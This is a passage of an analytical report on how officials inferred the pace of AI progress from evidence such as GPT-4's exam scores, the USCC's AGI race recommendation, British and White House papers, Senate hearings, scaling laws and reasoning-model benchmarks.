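| Length of task AI can complete | doubling every 7 months | 7 months |

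Only the last of these figures, task length, measures what AI can do. Computing power is an input, and revenue shows how much customers pay. The Council took the task-length figure from METR's March 2025 work, and its chart of that trend includes DeepSeek R1 as one point among many. A single release matters little to the economists' argument because they based their view on six years of data.

The economists gave no date for AGI. They defined it as a hypothetical AI that could perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, and noted that five leading American companies were trying to build AGI or superintelligence. They called its implications "an important topic deserving of further study" but placed it "generally outside the scope" of their analysis. Their discussion of growth shows one reason. Most of the estimates they cite have AI raising the size of the economy by between 1% and 45%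 over a decade or more. In the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 model of machines that can do all human work, the economy grows by 45% every year. Forecasts that assume AI will replace only some human labour cannot easily accommodate that case. Leaving AGI out was a choice of method and does not show that the economists thought it was far away, nor does the phrase "doubling every few months" show that they thought it was near.

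The paper does not report a change in the Council's own view of AI's pace either. It mentions that economists were re-evaluating long-term GDP projections, but that is a change of view about the economy. A reader would have to compare the paper with the Council's earlier work, such as the 2024 economic report, to find out whether the Council had come to expect faster progress.

The Council of Economic Advisers described policies for growth that were meant to secure American dominance: tax breaks for investment, faster permits for data centres, deregulation and more energy production. If AI were changing as quickly as the council wrote, one might also expect plans to retrain workers or test new models, but it did not give these comparable prominence. The paper thus expresses a belief about pace, limited to current trends, but its policies rest mostly on a belief about US–China standing.

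The White House's annual economic report of April 2026 repeated the claim about speed and the caveat about AGI almost word for word, in a chapter called *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. The repetition shows that the administration stood by the passage, but it isn't an independent judgement about pace, so the two passages count as one official statement.

### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme

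The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) initially looks like the clearest expression of a belief about AI's pace in any American document of its time. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of others in the defence supply chain. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

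They gave no date by which they expected AGI and did not say that progress had surprised them. They used the word "pace" in a request for funding "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Leadership and racing mean little here without the reference to the United States. Their proposal to give American companies money and priority also fits a concern about rivalry.

Neither o3 nor R1 could have prompted the recommendation, because the commissioners described the report as current as of 11 October 2024, before either model was announced. The first version of o1 was already out and could in principle have influenced them, but they cited no model in the recommendation.

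The evidence in the report's technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is mostly about standing. The commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models. They cited engineers and industry insiders who put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said at least two years. They also cited analysts who thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models were about as good as GPT-4 on some measures. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so that implies a lag of about 15 months by the definition above.

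In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and Lovely objected that the report offered no evidence for this. He argued that China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set ordinary industrial targets. He also noticed that the commissioners defined AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best of them. The two could arrive years apart, which complicates any attempt to infer a date for AGI from the report.

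Axios interviewed two commissioners for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025). Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be first. He recalled that when he put the proposal to his colleagues, he told them to plan on being "surprised at how advanced China is", possibly at very short notice. By his account, he made this planning assumption about China's standing before R1 appeared. His remark about everyone's direction suggests that he thought AGI was achievable, but he didn't say how soon.

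### Does a race need a finishing line?

A serious objection to reading the recommendation as a belief only about US–China standing is that nobody races towards something they expect in 200 years. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb about three years after it began, so commissioners who chose that comparison presumably thought AGI could arrive within years or, at most, a couple of decades. On this view, every call to win a race to AGI implies a belief about pace, which a test that looks for explicit dates will miss.

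The objection is partly right, since a commissioner who was sure that AGI was a century away would hardly have asked for the highest priority in the defence supply chain. But a commissioner could have asked for it with only a weak belief that AGI was near. An official who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5% could still support the programme because they thought coming second would be disastrous, and a colleague who put the chance at 60% could vote for the same text. Suppose, for illustration, that officials who expect AGI soon have a 90% chance of backing such a programme and the others have a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, the same as for the doubtful test in the earlier example, so a vote for the programme would raise a reader's estimate that an official expects AGI soon from 20% to only about 27%.

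The argument is weaker still when officials don't state the goal of the race. Senator Pete Ricketts, quoted in *What Washington Says About AGI*, said that the finish line was "far less clear" than it had been for the moon landing and that it "may be" AGI. Countries can also compete for markets, talent or military advantage without expecting the competition to end. In the outlets CSET studied, the share of AI coverage that used race language peaked in 2015, when few forecasters expected AGI soon.

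People may also talk about a race for reasons that have little to do with their forecasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the US–China race began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. The argument is also that many people who promote the idea of a US–China race benefit from it through investment and looser rules. Even if that is overstated, it is another reason to expect race talk from people with very different views about timing.

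A coder can therefore record a call to race to AGI as weakly implying a belief about pace, and record any stated date or rate separately. To show that the belief had changed, the coder would also need evidence such as an earlier text in which the same officials expected AGI later or thought it not worth pursuing. The USCC's recommendation contains no such comparison.

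## What GPT-4's exam scores measured

Most of the results OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 came from exams that people take to enter universities and professions. Officials who had never read about an AI benchmark could understand a score in the "top 10%" on the bar exam, and government documents later cited such results. How much the scores should have changed beliefs about the pace of AI depends on how OpenAI got them and which test-takers it compared GPT-4 with.

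### How OpenAI ran the exams

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company tested GPT-4 on recent official exams where these were public, and otherwise on practice exams from study books it bought. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. On multiple-choice sections, staff showed the model a few similar questions with worked explanations, had it write an explanation for the new question, and recorded the letter it chose. For most exams, they refined this method on one version and then ran the model once on a second version to get the score.

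GPT-4 also got only one attempt at each written answer. Outside contractors experienced in marking such essays graded the exams that test writing, and OpenAI graded the other written answers against official marking guidelines. OpenAI then combined the section scores using an approximation of each exam's real formula and estimated a percentile.

The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools, and the GRE is a test for graduate study. Advanced Placement (AP) exams test high school students on university-level material and are marked from 1 to 5.

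| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
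| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |

GPT-4 scored no better than GPT-3.5 on the three writing exams. It ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150, six points fewer than GPT-3.5. The bar exam result is odd by comparison, because half the marks on that exam are for written answers, yet GPT-4 placed about 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5.

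### From 298 points to "top 10%"

OpenAI did not run the bar exam itself. Researchers from the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre did, and Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, describe how. Most American states require aspiring lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days:

| Part | Points available | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
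|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Six essay questions | 120 | 60 | 84 |
| Two practical writing tasks | 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 213 | 297 |

OpenAI's report has 298 for the same exam. Either total is a comfortable pass, since states set the pass mark between 260 and 273.

GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, which converts to 157 points on the exam's scale. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written parts and gave it an average of 4.2 out of 6, or 70%. The researchers converted this directly into 70% of the available points, which is 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. Real examiners instead scale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores.

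The percentile is much harder to trace. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for total scores. OpenAI cited sources for its other percentiles but none for this one. An early draft by Katz and colleagues put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile and mentioned, in a footnote, a chart from a recent exam that was "generally available online". The ABA Journal reported the figure to lawyers in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

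Eric Martínez, who re-evaluated the result, looked for a chart that would give this answer and found one for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. It placed a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower. This was still the case in February 2026, when 71% of candidates were repeating the exam and the average multiple-choice score was 131.2, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026). The July average was 140.7 (NCBE, 2026).

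Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the people he compared it with:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th or 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

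The February and July figures come from the Illinois charts. Martínez had to estimate the distribution for first-time candidates. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, twice their average multiple-choice score, and worked out the spread from New York pass rates. GPT-4 scored only about 10 points above that average, so it ranked no higher than the 62nd percentile.

His summary puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, and his detailed results put it at the 45th. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile of first-timers, the standard deviation is about 34 points, and about 30 of every 100 first-timers fall below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it outscores 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46%. By either of his figures, GPT-4 did about as well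 as a typical successful candidate, far from the top 10%.

### Checking the score itself

Martínez also checked whether GPT-4's multiple-choice score could be reproduced. He ran that part of the exam 50 times with varied settings, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly on average, almost exactly the original figure. The wording of the prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when he only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he added context and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

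He had more serious doubts about the written parts. The graders used no official marking guidelines, and compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland that had no published marks. The graders reported no training as bar examiners, and they knew which answers came from the model. Katz and colleagues disclosed most of this. They said they had tried to mark conservatively, and that colleagues who looked at a selection of the answers were at least as generous. They also made the task somewhat easier by giving GPT-4 each essay question in parts, because it wrote more detailed answers that way.

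A small marking error would change GPT-4's ranking a great deal. Martínez calculated that if its written answers deserved nine fewer points, its rank on them would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time takers and below the 5th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed the whole exam, because it scored 28 points above the passing mark in most states.

### From an exam pass to fast progress

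The scores could support a belief about pace through an argument like this:

1. GPT-4 did well on professional exams it had not seen before.
2. People who do well on such exams are close to professional ability, so GPT-4 is too.
3. OpenAI's previous model was far below that level only months earlier.
4. Therefore, AI is advancing fast.

People almost immediately began to treat exam scores as evidence of ability at work. The day after GPT-4's release, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) said the bar exam result proved that AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

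Critics first questioned whether the exam questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI checked by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searching the training data for them. It found none of the bar exam questions but 39% of the LSAT questions, 35% of those on the GRE's quantitative section and between 79% and 100% of the material in the three writing exams. Where it could, it recalculated the score without the leaked questions and reported the lower of the two results.

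The leaks that OpenAI found do not seem to have helped GPT-4 much. It got 64% of the leaked LSAT questions right and 84% of the others, and the writing exams, which had the most leaked material, were among its worst. But OpenAI's check could easily miss leaks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, that it would not detect a question whose names and numbers had changed.

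Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence of memorisation came from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. They found that the model could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after 12 September. OpenAI's own Codeforces test used recent problems, which explains GPT-4's poor result on it, but most of the other exams had no such safeguard.

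Narayanan and Kapoor thought the bar exam was an exception, because OpenAI's partners had probably written a new one. They were right about the essay questions and practical tasks, which came from the July 2022 exam, after the training data ended. The multiple-choice questions were older official ones, but the NCBE sells them as a practice exam rather than publishing them for free, and OpenAI found no match for them in the training data. The objection that GPT-4 had already seen the questions is therefore weak for the bar exam and stronger for exams whose past papers are free to the public.

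The claim that passing an exam shows professional ability is the weakest part of the argument. The bar exam is a rough signal of a person's ability because someone who has learned that much law in law school has usually also learned to reason about it. A language model may know the law without being able to reason about it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that bar exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which is language models' greatest strength, and that a model which has seen many similar questions can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. They wanted researchers to study professionals doing real work with AI tools instead.

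Bar examiners share some of this concern about what the exam tests. In July 2026, ten jurisdictions switched to a new version that ABA Journal describes as focusing more on lawyering skills than on memorisation.

GPT-4's results on the practical writing tasks are a partial answer to the critics. Candidates get a file of documents and a small library of law from an invented state, and must use these rather than their knowledge of real law to write something like a memo for a supervising lawyer. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on these tasks than on the essays, and were surprised when it did equally well. But there were only two tasks, and the same two people marked them. Martínez, quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, concluded from the written results that language models "struggle on tasks that more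 closely resemble what a lawyer does".

### The jump over GPT-3.5

Officials could reject the comparison with lawyers and still learn about the pace of AI progress from the improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same exam. Most of the corrections apply to both models and don't remove the gap between them. Among first-time candidates, Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd, compared with the 10th and 90th in OpenAI's account. He called the improvement impressive, possibly more so than the one OpenAI reported, because GPT-3.5 had been worse than people thought.

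The multiple-choice part gives the clearest comparison because scoring it requires neither human graders nor percentiles. ChatGPT got 49.2% right and GPT-4 got 75.7%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out or recall the answer, ChatGPT could answer about 32% of the questions without guessing and GPT-4 about 68%. Memorisation of leaked questions could explain that difference only if it helped GPT-4 much more than ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that it did.

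The improvement in the written parts, from an average of about 3 out of 6 to 4.2, is less certain because the graders knew which model had written each answer. Independent contractors marked the GRE and AP English essays and found no improvement. Both results may be right, since graders mark bar essays on finding and applying the correct rule, and English essays on the quality of the writing.

GPT-4 appeared three and a half months after ChatGPT, but the gap between releases is a poor measure of how long it took to make the better model. OpenAI ran one of its exams, a biology olympiad semifinal, on a version of GPT-4 dated 16 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. GPT-3, from 2020, is a better starting point. A version of it got 34.2% on the same multiple-choice questions, so the rise to 75.7% took nearly three years. That is still fast, but much slower than the gap between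 ChatGPT and GPT-4 suggests.

In a 2022 paper, Katz and Bommarito predicted that a model could pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam within 18 months, so GPT-4's result was not a shock to them. OpenAI had also predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next token in a body of computer code, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. This was arguably stronger evidence about the pace of AI than any exam rank, because it suggested that developers could keep improving models by using more computing power. OpenAI did not claim to have predicted the exam scores.

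The scores were evidence of how fast AI was improving and, to some extent, of how it might affect professional jobs. They didn't measure where the US stood relative to China in AI, because OpenAI compared GPT-4 only with its own earlier model and with people.

### Where models stand on such exams now

Later models have far surpassed GPT-4's 2023 results on multiple-choice exams. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT. The test was published after their training data ended, so leaked questions cannot explain their scores. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly, and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 each missed one.

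ChatGPT 5.2 scored 93.5% on the NCBE practice exam and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92%, according to Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026). Descrybe was advertising its own legal AI, which it said got every question right. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) pointed out that the company ran the test itself and that anyone can buy the questions. GPT-4's 75.7% came from the same NCBE product, so the comparison is fairly direct, but the questions have been on sale for five years and may well be in the training data.

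Models have also improved on written answers in science. GPT-4 got about 70% on the written part of AP Physics 2. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models on Algebra-Based Free Response Questions* (Paul, 2026), three physicists marked four widely available models' answers to AP Physics questions, and each model averaged at least 82%.

Results on written law exams are less one-sided. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that the best models beat the top human candidates on Indian multiple-choice law exams. But on a written exam for advocates, all five graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a lower total than the human candidate it was compared with. At the University of Maryland, law professors graded GPT-5.5's final exams on the same curve as their students' and gave it grades from B+ to A+. In *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), Blair-Stanek and Tobin saw no clear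 gain over OpenAI's o3 a year earlier, though they warned that the sample was small.

The exams themselves may partly explain that plateau, since a model that already gets an A+ can't get a higher grade. Scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, may be nearing a similar ceiling. In October 2026, the leading models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranking were within two percentage points of each other, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first at 88.6%. Scores this high leave no room for another jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, however quickly AI improves.

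## How governments used GPT-4's exam scores

Officials were citing GPT-4's exam results within three months of its release. They mostly used them to illustrate what AI could already do, and based their forecasts on other evidence, such as growth in computing power and researchers' opinions. The clearest example is a British paper from October 2023, which contains an expression of surprise, several exam results and a forecast.

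### Britain's paper for the AI Safety Summit

UK officials wrote *Frontier AI* for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. They said the abilities of the best models were impressive and "have appeared faster than we expected". Governments seldom said this so plainly, but the officials did not explain who "we" were or what they had expected, and Britain's 2021 AI strategy had contained no forecast to compare the new models with. They stated at the top that the paper did not represent government policy or the views of the eight experts who had commented on it. One of those experts, Arvind Narayanan, had argued earlier that year that professional exams were a poor way to judge language models.

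The officials had better evidence for a related claim, that the pace of progress had "surprised forecasters and machine learning experts alike". They cited Ajeya Cotra's essay *Language models surprised us* and, for a similar statement, Levermore's scoring of forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI experts. Comparing old forecasts with what happened can show that people were surprised, which an exam score alone can't do.

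The officials mentioned success on school exams in their introduction and in a list of 12 things that frontier AI could do "with varying degrees of success and reliability". In the list, they wrote that models scored highly on school and undergraduate exams in many subjects, citing only OpenAI's technical report. They also reproduced a timeline of eight recent achievements from Epoch, an institute that tracks AI trends. Two of the eight are exam results: GPT-4's above-median scores on tests such as the GRE and the LSAT, and a pass on the American medical licensing exam. The main text does not mention the bar exam, for which OpenAI's percentile was the shakiest.

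They used only one result as evidence of how fast AI was improving. They wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were "released just months apart", but that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions while GPT-4 scored around the human median. They gave no source, but the description matches OpenAI's results on AP Calculus BC. The gap between the releases is weak evidence of speed because, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so it already had the model when ChatGPT came out. The "humans" were also high school students taking an exam in university-level calculus. Most adults would do far worse, so GPT-4 looked weaker in this comparison than it would have against the general population.

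### What the British forecast rested on

The UK government paper's forecast was that rapid progress would probably continue for several years. The officials based it on what developers were putting into their models:

| Input | Trend the officials reported |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | up 55-million-fold in ten years |
| Spending on that computing power | roughly tripling every year |
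| Cost of a given amount of computing power | falling about 30% a year |
| Computing power needed for a given result | halving every year, thanks to better algorithms |
| Training data | growing by more than 50% a year |

A 55-million-fold increase over ten years is about sixfold a year. Each year, better algorithms also doubled what developers could do with the same computing power, so the combined gain was close to twelvefold a year.

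The officials linked computing power to ability by arguing that models get steadily better at predicting the next word as computing power and data grow, and that models that predict text well also tend to do well on other tasks. One chart shows scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, rising with computing power. The chart comes from a separate analysis of benchmarks, not from the exam results OpenAI published with GPT-4. The officials also warned that nobody could reliably predict which particular abilities a larger model would gain.

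This forecast depended on continued funding, not on GPT-4's exam results. The officials noted that the computing power to train GPT-4 had reportedly cost $50 million. If that cost kept tripling every year, a single training run seven years later would cost more than $100 billion. They thought that sustaining the growth past 2030 would probably require new approaches.

They did cite other people's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. In some surveys, the median researcher gave it a more than 10% chance by 2035, and some forecasts based on computing costs were similar. Many other researchers, "if not most", did not expect it within 20 years. The 2021 strategy had offered no such dates, so the government had at least begun to publish forecasts, and perhaps to take them more seriously. It still hadn't adopted one as its own. Von der Leyen would later also attribute a forecast to others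 ("some expect") before adopting one herself ("we expect").

The Government Office for Science was warier of exams in a companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. It gave exam passes as an example of "limited planning and reasoning abilities" and added that the same models often failed at simple problems. For timelines, the office cited surveys from 2011 to 2022, in which the date given for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. Experts it consulted between April and September 2023 gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AGI, and some said never. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, though the office noted that many who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it. These dates do not show that experts had changed their minds, because the surveys and interviews covered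 different people and used different questions.

### Two briefings for Congress

The Congressional Research Service first briefed American legislators on GPT-4's exam results in June 2023. Its two-page briefing, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered them in half a sentence, as an example of GPT-4's improvement on various benchmarks, "such as scores on simulated graduate and professional exams". The briefing gave no scores, percentiles or forecast. It attributed the improvement of recent systems largely to their size, and described ChatGPT as reportedly the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

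Eight weeks later, *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a longer report by the same analyst, did not mention exams. It gave legislators almost the opposite impression of progress on benchmarks by quoting Stanford University's AI Index, which said that yearly improvement on many of them "continues to be marginal". The index had come out in April and took its examples from 2022, so it probably described the period before GPT-4. Both statements can also be true, because when a model already scores 95% on an old test, its successor can improve only slightly on that test but much more on a harder one.

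Harris also quoted two warnings that GPT-4's exam scores could not have prompted, because both came before its release. On 6 February 2023, five weeks before the release, the US intelligence agencies wrote that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were "proliferating faster than companies and governments can shape norms". On 8 March, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that AI posed grave security challenges for which the United States was unprepared.

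### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

Senators had more vivid evidence than exam scores. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May by playing a clip of what sounded like his own voice (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. In July, Blumenthal recalled that the clip had "mesmerized and deeply frightened" many people.

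His colleague Josh Hawley said the committee could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", and he took this as a sign of how rapidly it was changing. The argument is weak because public attention had grown much more suddenly than the technology's abilities. GPT-3 was almost three years old by then, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had remarked on its prose in 2021. Hawley also passed on a researcher's view that language models mattered at least as much as the internet, a comparison that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also made in its February 2024 report on language models. Someone could agree with that view and still expect slow progress, since the internet took decades to have its full effect.

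GPT-4 made an impression, but none of the senators or witnesses mentioned an exam score in their opening statements in May or July. Senator Dick Durbin mentioned software that could turn a website sketched on a napkin into working code, which sounds like a demonstration OpenAI gave at GPT-4's launch. Hawley's first question to Sam Altman was about a research paper in which language models predicted the results of opinion polls. The witnesses in May did not agree that human-level AI was near. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the senators that AI was moving "incredibly fast" but that AGI was "not that close", and suggested it might take 50 years.

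The July hearing contains clearer statements about pace. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal called the pace of development "stunningly fast" and said that it had accelerated because of "the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms". His claim is about the rate of development and doesn't depend on competition with another country. British officials named much the same causes three months later. Blumenthal also told the witnesses that they had all described a time horizon that people would have thought "unimaginable just a few years ago". This comes close to a senator reporting a changed belief about pace, which he credited to the expert witnesses.

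One of them, Yoshua Bengio, explained why he had changed his mind, citing the experience of conversation rather than test results. Systems "like ChatGPT" had surprised him and many others because it had become hard to tell whether one was talking to a person or a machine. Researchers who had thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away now believed that it could be "within a few years or decades". Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the senators about biological weapons. His company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people make them. Current models could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He added that the government officials Anthropic had briefed all found the results disquieting.

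### The White House economists and diminishing returns

A year after GPT-4's release, the president's Council of Economic Advisers discussed AI's progress without exam scores and without naming GPT-4. Its account is the White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Economic Report of the President for 2024. The economists agreed that AI had advanced rapidly in recent years. To show this, they charted results on six older benchmarks for tasks such as recognising handwriting, speech and images. They rescaled each benchmark so that the first AI result counted as −1 and human performance as 0:

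scaled score = (AI score − human score) ÷ (human score − first AI score)

On the chart's scale, an AI that scores 80 on a test gets −0.25 if people score 90 and the first AI scored 50. The chart stops at 2020, so it could not have shown the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The economists had adapted it from a 2022 article, and they may have left out the exams more for convenience than because they doubted them. They did have doubts about benchmarks in general, though, and cited research showing that a poorly chosen measure can make steady progress look like a sudden leap.

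Their main point about pace was that AI models showed diminishing returns, with each extra unit of data or computing power helping less than the one before. Among other works, they cited a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the British officials had cited as evidence that models improve predictably.

Both were right. In a scaling law, a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing power used to train it:

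error = a × (computing power)^(−b)

If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 0.89. An error of 100 falls to 89 after one tenfold increase, 79 after a second and 71 after a third. Developers can predict each reduction, but each requires ten times as much computing power as the last and is slightly smaller. At the sixfold yearly growth that the British officials reported, each tenfold increase takes about 15 months. If computing power only doubled every year, each would take more than three years.

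The two governments differed over what would happen next. The British officials expected developers to keep increasing their computing power for several years. The White House economists thought the speed of progress would depend mostly on innovations, although they added that diminishing returns did not mean performance had a fundamental limit. The interim international report on AI safety of May 2024, which Bengio chaired, reported, without taking a side, that some experts expected rapid progress from scaling up existing methods while others thought it would take new breakthroughs.

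When the economists studied jobs, they started with 16 work activities that AI seemed suited to. They found the occupations in which these activities mattered most and checked how difficult the work was on a seven-point scale. For checking compliance with rules, reviewing a form for completeness scores 1 and ruling on a complicated motion in court scores 6. About 20% of workers were in these occupations, and half of those workers did the easier kind of work, where AI could replace them more readily. This method does not assume that a model that can pass a bar exam can also practise law. Its weakness is that it relies on judgements about what AI will do well rather than on tests of any model.

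The chapter also provides the earlier text needed for comparison with the Council's January 2026 paper. In 2024 the economists stressed diminishing returns and warned that the excitement over generative AI might fade. Two years later the Council wrote that the speed of change "cannot be overstated". The Council's published view of the pace of change had clearly shifted, but the president and the Council's members had also changed, so individual economists may not have changed their minds.

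### How much credit the exam scores deserve

Surveys measure changed expectations more directly than official documents do. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and public warnings from prominent researchers all came between the two surveys, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which of them mattered. The forecasts also depended heavily on the question's wording. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, researchers gave a combined forecast of 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

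Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in the same two years. The most notable change was among Republicans, a majority of whom came to support government regulation of AI. The survey is good evidence that officials changed what they wanted done, but poor evidence of how fast they expected AI to advance, since a mayor might favour regulation because of fake videos that already exist.

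ChatGPT's popularity and GPT-4's abilities are also hard to separate because, as the Congressional Research Service briefing noted, people who paid for ChatGPT in 2023 were using GPT-4. When Bengio spoke of systems like ChatGPT, he may have meant both. Exam scores could also have had an indirect effect, by impressing researchers who then gave officials earlier dates. Nothing in Bengio's testimony suggests this, but other experts may have had different reasons for their dates.

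Still, exam scores probably had only a small effect on what officials expected. ChatGPT's fame did more to bring about the hearings, the earlier dates came from experts, and the one detailed government forecast was based on computing power, data and algorithms. British officials took only a few examples from the exam results OpenAI published in March 2023, and Congress gave them half a sentence. Their most important use was in the calculus comparison, the only place in these documents where an official used one of GPT-4's exam scores to argue that AI was improving quickly.

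## What o1 and o3 scored on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it highlighted two benchmarks on which most earlier models had done badly. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy, while FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that can take an expert hours or days. o3's scores impressed people because they were so far above those of earlier models, not because they suggested a comparison with a profession, as GPT-4's exam results had. Whether such gains would continue depended partly on how OpenAI had achieved these.

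### How reasoning models work

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a number in mathematics or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working, known as a chain of thought, before each answer. The computer marks the answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI kept most details of its method secret, but DeepSeek published a similar one with R1 a month after the o3 announcement.

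OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 had learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. All of this takes extra tokens, which is one reason a model does better with more test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer.

A developer can also use test-time compute to make many attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will be right. A program that can recognise the right answer would then raise the success rate from 5% to 96%. Without such a program, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

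OpenAI used both approaches on the AIME, a contest with 15 questions for strong high school mathematicians:

| Model and method | Average score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier model | 1.8 of 15 (12%) |
| o1, one attempt | 11.1 (74%) |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 12.5 (83%) |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a scoring program | 13.9 (93%) |

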